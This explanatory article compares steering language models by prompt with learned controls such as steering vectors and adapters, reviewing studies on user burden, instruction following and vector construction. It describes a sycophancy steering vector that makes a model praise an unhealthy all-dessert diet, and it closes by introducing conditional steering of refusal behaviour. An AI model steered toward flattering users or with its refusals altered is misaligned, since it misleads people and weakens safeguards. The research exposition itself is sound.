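# Steering Language Models by Prompt or by Learned Control: What Each Asks of the User and How Finely Each Works

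## What are the two ways of steering a language model?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies train these models to follow instructions, so the usual way to change a model's writing is to ask for something shorter or warmer, in French, or suited to a ten-year-old. The prompt is all the text the model receives, including the user's request and any standing instructions. The system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer or a user's settings place before the conversation.

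The other way is to use a learned control, a change to the model's inner workings that shifts a behaviour without an instruction in the prompt. Researchers can compute this change from examples of the behaviour. It may be a change to the model's own weights (the numbers set during training), an adapter (a small set of extra weights) or a steering vector (a list of numbers added while the model runs).

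Extra computation is rarely a reason to choose one method over the other. Wu (2025) calculated the overhead for a typical model with 7 billion weights in *On representation steering*. An instruction of 400 tokens, very roughly 300 words, adds well under 1 percent to the computation once a conversation runs to a few thousand tokens, and a steering vector adds less than a thousandth of a percent. The differences that matter to users are how much work each method leaves to them and how finely it can set a behaviour.

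### Where each method acts

Take an assistant that should write somewhat more formally. To see where one could intervene, it helps to follow a sentence through the model.

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model holds a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Wu's example, and passes it through a stack of layers. The list at a given layer is the token's activation. Each layer reads the activation and adds something to it, and this running sum is the residual stream. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the update in two steps, where hᵢ is the activation of the i-th token:

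h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attention(h₁, …, hᵢ)

hᵢ (next layer) = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

For each token, attention combines information from that token and the ones before it, weighting some more heavily than others. The MLP, a small neural network, then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

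An instruction such as "Write somewhat more formally" doesn't change this machinery. It adds a few tokens with their own activations, which attention can draw on at every word of the reply. A prompt therefore changes activations too, but indirectly. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measures this effect by comparing the activations of the same tokens with and without the steering instruction. The difference depends on the weights, the instruction, the original request and the reply so far, so it can vary from one word to the next.

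Activation steering makes the push directly. Since every layer only adds to the residual stream, a programmer can add something as well, and the later layers will process the sum like any other activation. In the basic version,

h becomes h + αv.

Here α is the steering coefficient and v is the steering vector, a direction in activation space that researchers compute from contrasting examples, such as formal and casual replies. A positive α pushes towards formality, a negative one pushes away from it, and zero switches the control off. This method requires access to the activations while the model runs, which the public has for open models but not for most commercial ones.

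Fine-tuning, which changes the weights through further training, is closely related to adding a vector. *Why Steering Works* (2026) starts from the basic operation inside a layer, Wh + b, where W is a table of weights and b is a fixed list of numbers. An ordinary weight change replaces W with W + mΔW, and may change b as well. LoRA, a common type of adapter, replaces W with W + mBA, where B and A are two thin tables that take up far less space. A steering vector leaves W alone and replaces b with b + mΔb. The multiplier m sets the strength in every case, so weight changes can be made stronger or weaker, just as steering vectors can.

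If one such operation takes in 4,096 numbers and produces 4,096, a full change to it involves about 16.8 million numbers, a LoRA of the small size Wu uses as an example involves 65,536, and a steering vector involves 4,096. The vector adds the same amount whatever h is, while the effect of a weight change depends on h, and so on what the text is about at that point. Fine-tuning can therefore act differently in different contexts.

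*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes methods by how easily they can be undone. Deleting the instruction or setting α to zero restores the model's original behavior at once. Detaching an adapter does the same, because the original weights stayed frozen. Full fine-tuning is hard to undo unless somebody kept a copy of the original weights.

### The same wish in four forms

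Here is the wish for a somewhat more formal assistant as each method would express it.

| Form | What someone writes or sets | What changes | What carries the "somewhat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Write somewhat more formally." | The prompt | A vague word |
| Instruction with a stated strength | "Formality: 7 out of 10." | The prompt | A number the model reads as text |
| Coefficient | α = 2 on a formality vector | The activations | A number that multiplies the vector |
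| Fine-tuned default | Nothing at the time of use; a developer has trained the model on fairly formal replies | The weights | The choice of training examples |

A prompt can ask for formality of "7 out of 10", and a learned control can be set to "α = 2", but the two numbers work quite differently. The 7 is another token in the prompt, and the model's writing may not have ten evenly spaced levels of formality to match. The α scales the change made to the activations at the steered layer, so doubling it doubles that change. A reader may not find the resulting text twice as formal, and it may not still be readable.

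A prompt can include an exception in one sentence, an advantage missing from the table. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality*, a guide for developers, includes a ready-made "Professional" system prompt for a "focused, formal, and exacting" agent. The prompt ends with an instruction not to force this manner onto emails, posts or code comments that the user requests. A vector with a constant coefficient would affect those too, unless a programmer added a rule for switching it off.

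### What the user has to do

User burden is the work a person must do to get the behaviour they want. It has four parts: knowing what they want, describing it, repeating it, and checking and correcting the result.

Users first have to know what to ask for, a step people often skip. *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a woman on a low income who asks for a restaurant because she wants to treat herself, and gets a Michelin-starred suggestion she cannot afford. Her budget is a latent preference, meaning one she has not stated. At a cold start, when the system has no history with her, it has nothing to infer the budget from. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) describes the same difficulty for writers as one of recall versus recognition. A writer may notice at once that a draft improves when it becomes less deferential, without ever having thought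 to ask for that.

Once users know what they want, they have to put it into words, and the hard part is saying how much. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes people falling back on phrases like "more concise" and then "not that concise". Over a long chat, the preferences scatter across messages, and users lose track of which instruction produced which change. A system prompt or a stored coefficient can spare them much of the repetition, but they still have to check the results. Someone who moves a slider has to read the new draft and may have to wait for it. In Mallavarapu and Gu's prototype, each slider adjustment took about 15 seconds on average.

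### Three senses of "finely"

Granularity is how finely one can set a behaviour, and the word covers three separate abilities.

Strength is the number of levels of a trait that a method can reliably reach. *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses ten levels for each of five traits, including formality. Its anger scale starts around "Let's work on this issue together", reaches "We're not on the same page" at level 6 and ends with "I won't tolerate this madness!" To make an assistant *somewhat* more formal, a method needs at least one reliable level between the assistant's usual style and that of a contract.

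Specificity is how exact the target can be. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, test it with targets at three levels: what to express, how to express it, and which exact words to use. For example, the broad version of their redundancy target is to be more redundant, the narrower version is to restate a point immediately in other words, and the narrowest is to include the characters "(i.e.,". For formality, the three levels might be "be formal", "use titles and surnames", and "open with *Dear Professor Lind*".

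Independence is whether one trait can change without changing others. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked models to make texts harder to read, without mentioning formality. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, also made them more formal. The researchers call this kind of unrequested change a side effect, and distinguish it from miscalibration, which is too much or too little of what the user requested. In the assistant's emails, stiffness would be miscalibration and a doubling in length would be a side effect.

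"Finer control" can mean finer adjustment of a behavior's strength or a more specific target, and a method can be fine in one sense and coarse in the other. A claim that one method gives finer control therefore means little unless the sense is specified. A steering coefficient can take any value, so in principle it offers unlimited levels of strength. But on personality targets with Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, Xu and colleagues found that simple steering vectors, which are averaged from examples, scored 3.10 out of 4 when the target was broad and 0.05 when it was an exact wording. Vectors that the researchers trained instead scored 2.12 on exact wording. A plain written instruction scored 2.99 on the broad target and 3.17 on the exact wording. Instructions seem to have the opposite profile, since they can easily name an exact phrase but can express degree only through words like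 "somewhat" or a number in the text.

Those scores come from GPT-4.1-mini acting as an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. LLM judges make large experiments affordable, but their grades only approximate those people would give. Zhang and colleagues rated the trait intensity of 126 outputs themselves, and their ratings agreed moderately with GPT-5-mini's (κ = 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement at that level is a concern when testing whether level 6 differs from level 7.

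### Who sets the dial

How a method changes the model is a separate question from who chooses the setting. People often confuse the two, mostly because of sliders, which look like learned controls but don't have to be.

The text editor in *Textoshop* (2024) has sliders from 0 to 10 for formality, sentiment and complexity, which give 1,331 combinations. The software turns the slider settings into prompts for OpenAI's GPT-4o, so prompts still steer the model even though the user doesn't write them. The editor also lets users stretch or shrink a passage to a given length. Because GPT-4o was unreliable at hitting a word count, the software prompts it eight times with slightly different targets and keeps the combination of results closest to the right length, which automates the rephrasing and retrying that users would otherwise do by hand.

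Mallavarapu and Gu's sliders look much the same and set steering coefficients inside an open model, Qwen3.5-4B. An algorithm chooses which dimensions to offer, based on how the model's own drafts for each request vary, and the writer chooses the values. If people find such sliders easier than typing, the reason may be the slider and not the steering vector. Finding out would require a comparison that holds one of them fixed.

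Some systems combine the two mechanisms. With *DIAL* (2026), a person writes an ordinary instruction such as "Keep it short" and then picks a number, rather than a word like "somewhat", to set how strongly the model should follow it. An adapter applies both the instruction and the number by editing the model's activations.

Outsiders often cannot tell which mechanism a commercial product uses. On December 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that users could set traits such as warmth to more, less or default, as Engadget reported in *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes the intended effects. For instance, choosing less warmth should not change the length or completeness of a reply, so the warmth setting is meant to work independently of both. The page does not explain whether the menu adds words to a system prompt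 or does something else.

Either the user or software can control the same steering mechanism. Bo and colleagues built three chatbots on the same kind of steering vector. In the first, the user moves a slider during the conversation. In the second, the user compares sample replies beforehand, and the software calculates a coefficient from those choices. The third asks the least of the user but has no visible control and doesn't let them choose the setting. Instead, an algorithm adjusts the coefficient in the background, guessing from the tone of the user's messages whether they liked the previous reply.

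## What does steering by prompt ask of the user?

With a plain prompt, the user has to put everything they want into writing. Older software required less of the user. Someone who clicks the Bold button in a word processor has to find the button, but hardly has to work out an intention first. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* that interface designers could mostly take the intention for granted and concentrate on the steps that follow it. With a language model, those steps nearly disappear, and most of the user's work is forming the intention.

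### Knowing what one wants

Subramonyam and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Write a toast for Taylor", which is a complete request but will probably produce a bland result. In their better version, the user mentions that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring, and asks for warmth, a joke, about five minutes of text and good wishes for the golf course. The user may not have decided any of that before typing. Subramonyam and colleagues divide the difficulty into three gaps: not knowing what the model could do with the task, not knowing how to instruct it, and not knowing what to expect back.

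Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, compare the user to a manager who delegates, and who therefore has to understand the goal, break it into tasks that someone else can do, judge the results and change the plan when they are wrong. This takes metacognition, the ability to monitor and direct one's own thinking. Before asking for an email, for instance, users have to work out what they want to convey. Both papers are theoretical and draw on psychology and other people's user studies, so they explain why prompting might be hard but don't measure how hard it is.

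People who can't foresee what they want tend to discover it by trial and error. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied how people without AI expertise try and fail to design prompts. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) cite that study for the habit of writing a short prompt, waiting for something to go wrong, adding an instruction and repeating. They see the same habit among professional developers. But it reveals only the failures that appear in the replies someone happens to read.

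Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a travel assistant. Its developer has specified a friendly tone and ruled out bookings, but hasn't mentioned visas. A reminder about visas matters only for trips abroad, so a developer who tests the assistant on domestic trips won't notice that it's missing. Other omissions, such as not ruling out dangerous activities, rarely cause trouble but are serious when they do. Some are hard to spot even in a bad reply. For example, a reader has to know a city to see that an itinerary sends people back and forth across it.

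### What the model does with the gaps

Yang and colleagues studied what happens to requirements that a prompt leaves unstated. They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They wrote prompts that each stated 10 of a task's 20 requirements, then checked the replies against all 20. They tested Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers.

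Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6 percent on average, but in 41.1 percent of cases they still met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. They did best on format (70.7 percent), where most people want similar things, and worst on requirements that apply only under some condition (22.9 percent), like the visa reminder. Models met 65.2 percent of the requirements that Yang and colleagues took from developers' existing prompts without being told, so developers were often asking for things the models would have done anyway.

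A model update can also remove, without notice, behaviour that the prompt never requested. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o between May and August 2024, the model became 48 percent less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't request it. Across the updates that Yang and colleagues examined, large drops were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. They consider this mainly a problem for developers, since a person chatting needs only one good reply. Someone who has relied on the same saved instructions for a year is closer to the developer's position.

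### Putting it into words

Even users who know what they want can fail to get it across. In the survey *Generative artificial intelligence prompting strategies among Chinese university students across academic tasks* (2026), 40 percent of the students who commented on their difficulties described a mismatch between what they meant and what the model did. Another 23.3 percent had trouble formulating the prompt at all. One student had described things in great detail and found that "it still does not understand what I mean". The percentages are all multiples of a thirtieth, which suggests that few students commented, and self-reports can't establish whether the prompt or the model was at fault. The complaint is still informative because the student had already added detail, which is the usual advice.

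Small differences in phrasing matter too. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews an experiment in which Dong and colleagues gave models several close variants of the same task and counted a success only if the model handled every variant. Scores fell by as much as 61.8 percent. GPT-5's score fell the least, by 18.3 percent. A user who finds a phrasing that works therefore can't assume that a similar one will.

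Strength is still the hardest thing to specify in words. A prompt can ask for Taylor's toast to be "about five minutes long", but humour has no unit. Words like "more" are also relative to the model's default, so if an update shifts that default, as with GPT-4o's skimmable text, the same "more" produces a different result.

### When there are many instructions

Adding requirements to an incomplete prompt can make models follow them less reliably. Yang and colleagues found that models met a requirement 98.7 percent of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0 percent for GPT-4o and 79.7 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. Some requirements conflicted, but models also met others less often without any obvious conflict. On GPT-4o, compliance with a request to use analogies and examples fell by 81.3 percent.

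Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, tested many more instructions. They asked 20 models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words, each counting as one instruction. The best model included 68 percent of the words when given 500. Reasoning models such as o3 included nearly all the words up to about 150 and then declined, while GPT-4o began omitting words early. Models most favoured instructions near the top of the list when given around 150 to 200.

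Those figures are out of date. Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI systems, reran the test in May 2026 (*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, 2026). The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize built a bigger vocabulary to find their limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro started leaving words out at about 750. Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half the words by 5,000, while GPT 5.5 included 99 percent up to 5,000, apart from one dip.

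Yet two months later, *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) reported that models almost never obeyed 80 rules at once. Eliav asked Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open Qwen models to write a short essay. Five of the rules concerned its structure, such as the number of paragraphs and the exact closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. With 10 rules, 59 to 94 percent of replies obeyed all of them, depending on the model. This fell to 35 to 83 percent with 20 rules, 9 to 31 percent with 40, and at most 2 percent with 80.

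The results disagree partly because Arize measured the share of required words included, while Eliav counted replies with no violations. A model that obeyed each rule 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, would obey all 80 with a probability of 0.95⁸⁰, or in about one reply out of 60. But the difference in scoring can't be the whole explanation, because Eliav saw the same collapse when he scored only the five structural rules, which were in every prompt. Adding rules about words made models worse at counting paragraphs. Including a given word in a report is also an easy instruction to follow, and Arize acknowledges that success at it doesn't prove success at others.

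Few people chatting with an assistant have 80 rules, but someone with firm views on style might have 20, and even then replies regularly break one. Moving the rules to a different part of the prompt does not reliably help. At 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's compliance by 6.6 percentage points but lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7.

Cutting requirements from a prompt can help. Yang and colleagues built software that searches for the best subset to state, leaving out requirements that the model meets anyway or that interfere with its performance. On Llama-3.3-70B, it raised performance by 3.8 percent with prompts more than 40 percent shorter. But the software needs an automatic check for every requirement, which ordinary users don't have.

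### When the instructions are old

A user might mention disliking jazz and later ask what to do in New Orleans. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, built a test called PrefEval from 1,000 such pairs of preferences and questions, choosing questions for which a generic answer would violate the preference. They inserted unrelated conversation between the remark and the question. After 10 turns of this conversation (a turn is one message and its reply), most of the models they tested respected the preference less than 10 percent of the time.

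They also tried adding a sentence just before the final question to remind the model to consider the user's earlier preferences. The table gives the share of restaurant recommendations that respected the preference, for the three most recent models in the study.

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
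| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

Because the reminder doesn't repeat the preference, Gemini's jump from 7 to 91 percent means that the model could still access the preference after 10 turns but wasn't using it. After 300 turns, about 100,000 tokens, the reminder restored performance only for o1-preview.

All of these models date from 2024, and PrefEval tests passing remarks, which are easier to overlook than explicit instructions. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in simulated 50-turn chats, using explicit instructions drawn from real conversations, such as "All responses must be snarky". On average, compliance with a single instruction fell by 26 percent between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38 percent with three instructions given at the start, and by 63 percent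 with three introduced one after another. Flash Lite did best, but even its compliance fell by 40 percent in that last condition. The study did not include the leading labs' largest models, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains in them.

When Canaverde and colleagues replaced an instruction with a new one, compliance returned to its first-turn level, then declined faster than before. Repeating an old instruction can also help. In MMMT-IF, a 2024 experiment included in Kutomanov's review, restating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 percentage points. This is simple to do, but the user has to remember to do it.

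### Noticing and correcting failures

A user can repeat a dropped instruction only after noticing that the model dropped it. A missing word is harder to notice than a wrong one because the user has to remember asking for it. Jaroslawicz and colleagues distinguished omitting a required word from using a variant of it, such as "accountable" for "accountability". Omissions came to dominate as the lists of required words grew. With 500 required words, Llama 4 Scout omitted words about 35 times as often as it used variants.

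Relying on another model to check whether replies follow the instructions is not very safe. In an experiment by Harada and colleagues that Kutomanov describes, models received ten instructions at once. An LLM judge passed 65.7 percent of the replies as fully compliant, while a program that checked each instruction passed 21.3 percent.

When users notice a failure, they have to work out whether the prompt was unclear and needs rewording, or the model missed it and it needs repeating. Tankelevitch and colleagues argue that this depends on well-adjusted confidence in both one's prompts and one's judgement of the result. Users who are too sure of a prompt will blame the model, while those who are too unsure may keep rewriting a prompt that was fine. The model's first draft may also narrow what users ask for next. Subramonyam and colleagues, who compare revision to a game of twenty questions,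 warn that people fixate on the first examples they see.

### What products take over

Much of this work is repetitive, and chat products have taken over some of it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* describes a box where users write anything they want ChatGPT to consider. ChatGPT immediately applies the text to all chats, and users can edit or delete it at any time. The limit is 1,500 characters on the free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others. OpenAI recommends a system message for developers who want a similar effect, which suggests that custom instructions reach the model as text. Saved memories also reduce repetition by carrying details from one chat to the next.

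Roughly 250 words fit in 1,500 characters, enough for about 20 short rules. Eliav's results suggest that a user who fills that space with strict rules should expect some replies to break one. The model can also apply a standing instruction where it doesn't belong. OpenAI says it uses information from custom instructions to teach its model to adapt to them "without overdoing it".

Preset personalities save the user from having to describe a style. In November 2025, according to Engadget, OpenAI added Professional, Candid and Quirky to its "Base style and tone" menu. A month later it added a Characteristics menu, which now lets users choose More, Default or Less for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. OpenAI says these settings apply to the current chat and new ones, and work alongside the chosen personality, custom instructions and memories.

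The menu lets users recognize the style they want instead of having to describe it. OpenAI's help page shows sample replies to a request for job interview tips at the More and Less settings, so users can compare the two styles. But the menu offers only four traits and three levels, and the labels are loose, since More means "slightly more" for emojis. Anyone who wants a lot more emojis, or a trait that isn't on the menu, still has to write instructions.

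### What prompting gives in return

The best argument for prompting is the range of things people ask for. Canaverde and colleagues extracted instructions on style, format, language and length from a million conversations. After they discarded duplicates and instructions that were too subjective to judge or too specific to apply widely, 1,446 remained, including answering without pronouns, making grammar mistakes on purpose and writing as if to a child. Users can prompt for any of these without preparation, but to offer the same range through learned controls, someone would have to collect examples and compute a control for each instruction, or find a way to combine a smaller set of controls.

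A condition such as "mention visas if the trip is abroad" takes one line to write. Models seldom guess such a requirement, but they usually follow it when it is one of a few. Yang and colleagues report 98.7 percent compliance with single requirements. Tests with 80 rules or 50 turns are less typical of ordinary use, since most requests contain a handful of instructions and concern the next reply, and models are most reliable under those conditions.

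A prompt is also a record that anyone can read. If an assistant has become too stiff, its user can look through the custom instructions, find "always be professional" and delete it. They couldn't find the problem by reading a steering vector's 4,096 numbers. A prompt records only what someone asked for, not what the model does by default, so the user can't use it to explain a change that came with an update. Revisions to a prompt take effect immediately. When Canaverde and colleagues changed an instruction in the middle of a conversation, the models followed the new one with their usual first-turn accuracy, without retraining or new examples.

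### Do more capable models make it easier?

Users seem to expect a model to infer what they want it to do. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The biggest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from spelling out the requested action to leaving the model to infer it. The prompts come from conversations that users chose to share, which may have gone better than most.

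Better models have clearly made one part of the work lighter, since a user can now put a long list of simple demands in one prompt, which would have failed in 2025. Models seem to have improved more slowly at guessing what the list leaves out. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, o3-mini guessed 44.7 percent of unstated requirements, about a fifth more than Llama-3.3-70B, and they suggest that its reasoning step may help. Both models are old, and newer ones may well do better. A model can infer what most people want from a product description because its training contains that information, but even a more capable model can't tell from a one-line request that this particular user can't afford the restaurant.

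When a prompt leaves something out, the model has to ask for it or already know it. Asking requires the model to notice that something is missing, and Yang and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 in which models often failed to detect ambiguity in a request. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that some models hedge when a question is underspecified, some refuse and some ask for clarification. It also mentions a system by Sarkar and colleagues that improved replies by rewriting the user's instructions to fill in what they left out. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf of envisioning as an open problem, and calls for work on interfaces that make guiding a model easier and on models that understand their users better.

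Answering a model's questions also takes effort. If the model had asked the woman in Bo and colleagues' example about her budget, she could have answered in a few seconds and avoided the Michelin-starred suggestion. But the model would have had to pick that question out of dozens, including ones about diet, distance, noise and whether she was going alone. If it had asked them all, she would have had to answer dozens of questions after making a one-line request.

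## How does activation steering work, and who does the work?

With activation steering, users don't have to describe the trait they want or answer questions about it if somebody has already made a vector for it. For a trait like formality, that person has to decide what counts as formal, collect examples, turn them into a vector and test how strongly to apply it. The user then only sets a number, or lets software set it.

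### Making and using a vector

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tested a simple method on seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat, a family of open models from Meta. Their contrasting examples are multiple-choice questions. One proposes changing the model so that it uses more slang, and the model can (A) consent or (B) refuse. The researchers run the model on each question twice, ending the text with a different answer letter each time, and record the activation at that letter in a chosen layer. The two texts differ by only one token, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels most of what they share, such as the subject of the question. The steering vector is the average of these differences over all the questions.

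*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes an earlier method that used the difference between just two prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. Panickssery and colleagues describe that approach as inconsistent across behaviours and prompts, and they average over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise.

The arithmetic is easier to follow with three numbers per activation than with 4,096. Suppose the activations average (2, 1, 0) over formal replies and (0, 1, 1) over casual ones. Then

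v = (2, 1, 0) − (0, 1, 1) = (2, 0, −1).

Formal replies have a higher first number, a lower third number and the same second number, so adding this vector doesn't change the second number. Suppose the activation at the chosen layer is (1, 1, 1) as the model writes a new reply. With a coefficient of 0.5, the software adds half the vector, (1, 0, −0.5), and passes (2, 1, 0.5) to the next layer. It makes the same addition for every token of the reply.

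A coefficient of −0.5 would give (0, 1, 1.5), a push away from the formal examples and towards the casual ones. Panickssery and colleagues demonstrate this with a vector for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. When a user suggests eating only dessert at every meal, the model praises the idea at a coefficient of 2 and explains why it's unhealthy at −2.

The effect of a negative coefficient depends on the contrasting examples. If they were casual replies, it should make the text more casual. If they were the model's ordinary replies, it pushes the text past ordinary, toward something none of the examples showed.

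Before anyone can use the vector, its maker has to choose the layer, positions and coefficient, preferably by testing on examples not used to compute it. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer on 50 held-out questions and found the strongest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model. They add the vector at every position after the user's prompt, which leaves the prompt's activations unchanged. Large coefficients made the text worse, so they chose the range by reading the results.

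### Finding the direction

There are several other ways to compute a steering vector. Each requires different material and is designed to find something different, but the software adds the resulting vector in the same way. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many of these methods on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using 500 concepts for each of the four layers tested.

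Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a set of activations varies most. AxBench applies it to examples that contain the concept. If the concept is formality, those examples may differ mainly in topic, as a contract and a wedding invitation do, and that direction would capture topic instead. Adding casual texts makes formality more likely to be the main difference. The method also doesn't establish which way along the direction is more formal, so someone has to check.

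A linear probe is a small classifier. It multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the text is formal. Training adjusts the weights until the probe sorts the examples correctly, and the list of weights can then serve as a steering vector. But the weights are trained to recognise formality, not to produce it, and a number that reliably accompanies formal text may have little influence on the text the later layers produce. In AxBench, probes recognised concepts about as well as the difference in means did, but their average steering score was 0.098 out of 2, compared with 0.239 for the difference in means.

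Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, train the vector for steering directly. Their method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), uses preference pairs. Each pair has an instruction x, an ordinary reply y, and a reply yᶜ that contains the wanted concept. With the vector added, training should make yᶜ more likely than y. With the vector's direction removed from the activations, it should make y more likely than yᶜ. Two scores measure this:

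Δ⁺ = (β⁺ / |yᶜ|) log p(yᶜ | x, vector added) − (1 / |y|) log p(y | x, vector added)

Δ⁻ = (β⁻ / |y|) log p(y | x, direction removed) − (1 / |yᶜ|) log p(yᶜ | x, direction removed)

Training adjusts the vector to minimise the average of −[log σ(Δ⁺) + log σ(Δ⁻)], where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Dividing by the reply lengths |y| and |yᶜ| keeps long replies from scoring lower merely because they contain more tokens. The weight β⁺ is the larger of 1 and log p(y | x) − log p(yᶜ | x), calculated without steering, so training puts more weight on a reply that the unsteered model would hardly ever write. β⁻ is the same with the replies swapped.

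An earlier preference method, BiPO, compares each probability with that of the unsteered model, which tends to keep the steered model close to the unsteered one. Wu and colleagues dropped that comparison because steering is often meant to produce an unlikely reply, such as an answer about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

Removing a direction changes the activation less than using a large negative coefficient does. In the three-number example, the activation (1, 1, 1) contains one fifth of the vector (2, 0, −1). Subtracting that fifth gives (0.6, 1, 1.2), which has no component in the formal direction. A coefficient of −0.5 subtracts half the vector, which is more than the activation contained.

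A sparse autoencoder can supply a steering vector without examples of the trait. It is a separate neural network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding together a few directions, called features, from a list of thousands. A language model then labels each feature from the texts in which that feature is active. Someone who wants formality searches the labels for a suitable feature and uses it as the steering vector. Once the labeled list exists, each new trait takes very little work, but there may be no feature for the trait, or the label may be wrong. Wu and colleagues note in AxBench that the labels often describe particular words and miss broader ideas. Sparse autoencoder features averaged 0.165 on AxBench, below the difference in means. Vectors trained with RePS scored two and a half to four times as high as the difference in means on the same concepts, though prompts still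 beat them in most of the tests.

In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) automate the construction of steering vectors. They train a second network, called a hypernetwork, on thousands of concept descriptions so that it can produce a steering vector from a new description. FLAS, a later system described in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), also starts from a description but learns a direction of movement for every point in activation space, so the steering can vary with the activation. With both systems, nobody has to collect examples for each trait, but somebody again has to describe the trait in words.

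### Where the activations come from

Researchers usually treat the choice of example text as a minor detail. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters by changing only the activations from which they computed the vector. They steered three open models (Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) toward behaviors that included mentioning coffee, writing with lots of emojis, refusing, and answering with readable nonsense.

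For emojis, the source text could be a prompt (an instruction to write in an emoji-heavy style, then a question), that prompt with an emoji-filled answer, or the answer alone. The researchers either took the activation at the last token or averaged the activations over all tokens. The table shows the share of steered replies that an LLM judged to display the target and stay readable.

| Source text | Last token | Average of all tokens |
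|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best activations for building an emoji vector came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any emoji. Activations from the emoji-filled answers, the more obvious source, gave some of the worst results. Ye and colleagues conclude that a good steering signal comes from the point where the model is about to produce the behaviour.

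In an emoji-heavy answer, most tokens come shortly before another emoji, so it's hard to separate the two explanations. The researchers therefore tested tasks where the behaviour happens once, such as giving the opposite of a word. Activations recorded just before the model answered "small" to "big" steered far better than those from text that already contained the answer. The researchers also computed vectors from prompts and answers together, then removed the part that matched the activations from just before the behaviour, which lowered success on Gemma from 0.521 to 0.305.

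Those activations also contain irrelevant information, and Ye and colleagues found a way to subtract much of it. To make a vector for dogs, they give the model an instruction and some examples about dogs, then a question about stress and a reply that breaks off at "I feel less stressed with my". The activation at "my" reflects the question and the unfinished reply as well as the dogs. So they run the question and unfinished reply again without the instruction and examples, and subtract the second activation from the first. With vectors based on averages, success on Gemma was 0.863 with this method, compared with 0.601 for ordinary contrasting examples and 0.288 for no contrast.

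These figures come from the best layer and strength in each search, so a product with one fixed setting would probably do worse. All three models are also small. Still, the best of the simple sources was a written instruction, so somebody has to put the trait into words. They can do it once, and other people can use the vector without seeing the words. Goedecke, in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, suggests a way to try this at home by running a hundred prompts with and without the words "respond tersely" and subtracting one set of activations from the other.

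### Steering only when a condition holds

A vector doesn't have to affect every reply. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add a test that switches the vector on or off. They compute a condition vector c from contrasting prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones, and use it with the usual steering vector v:

h becomes h + f · αv.

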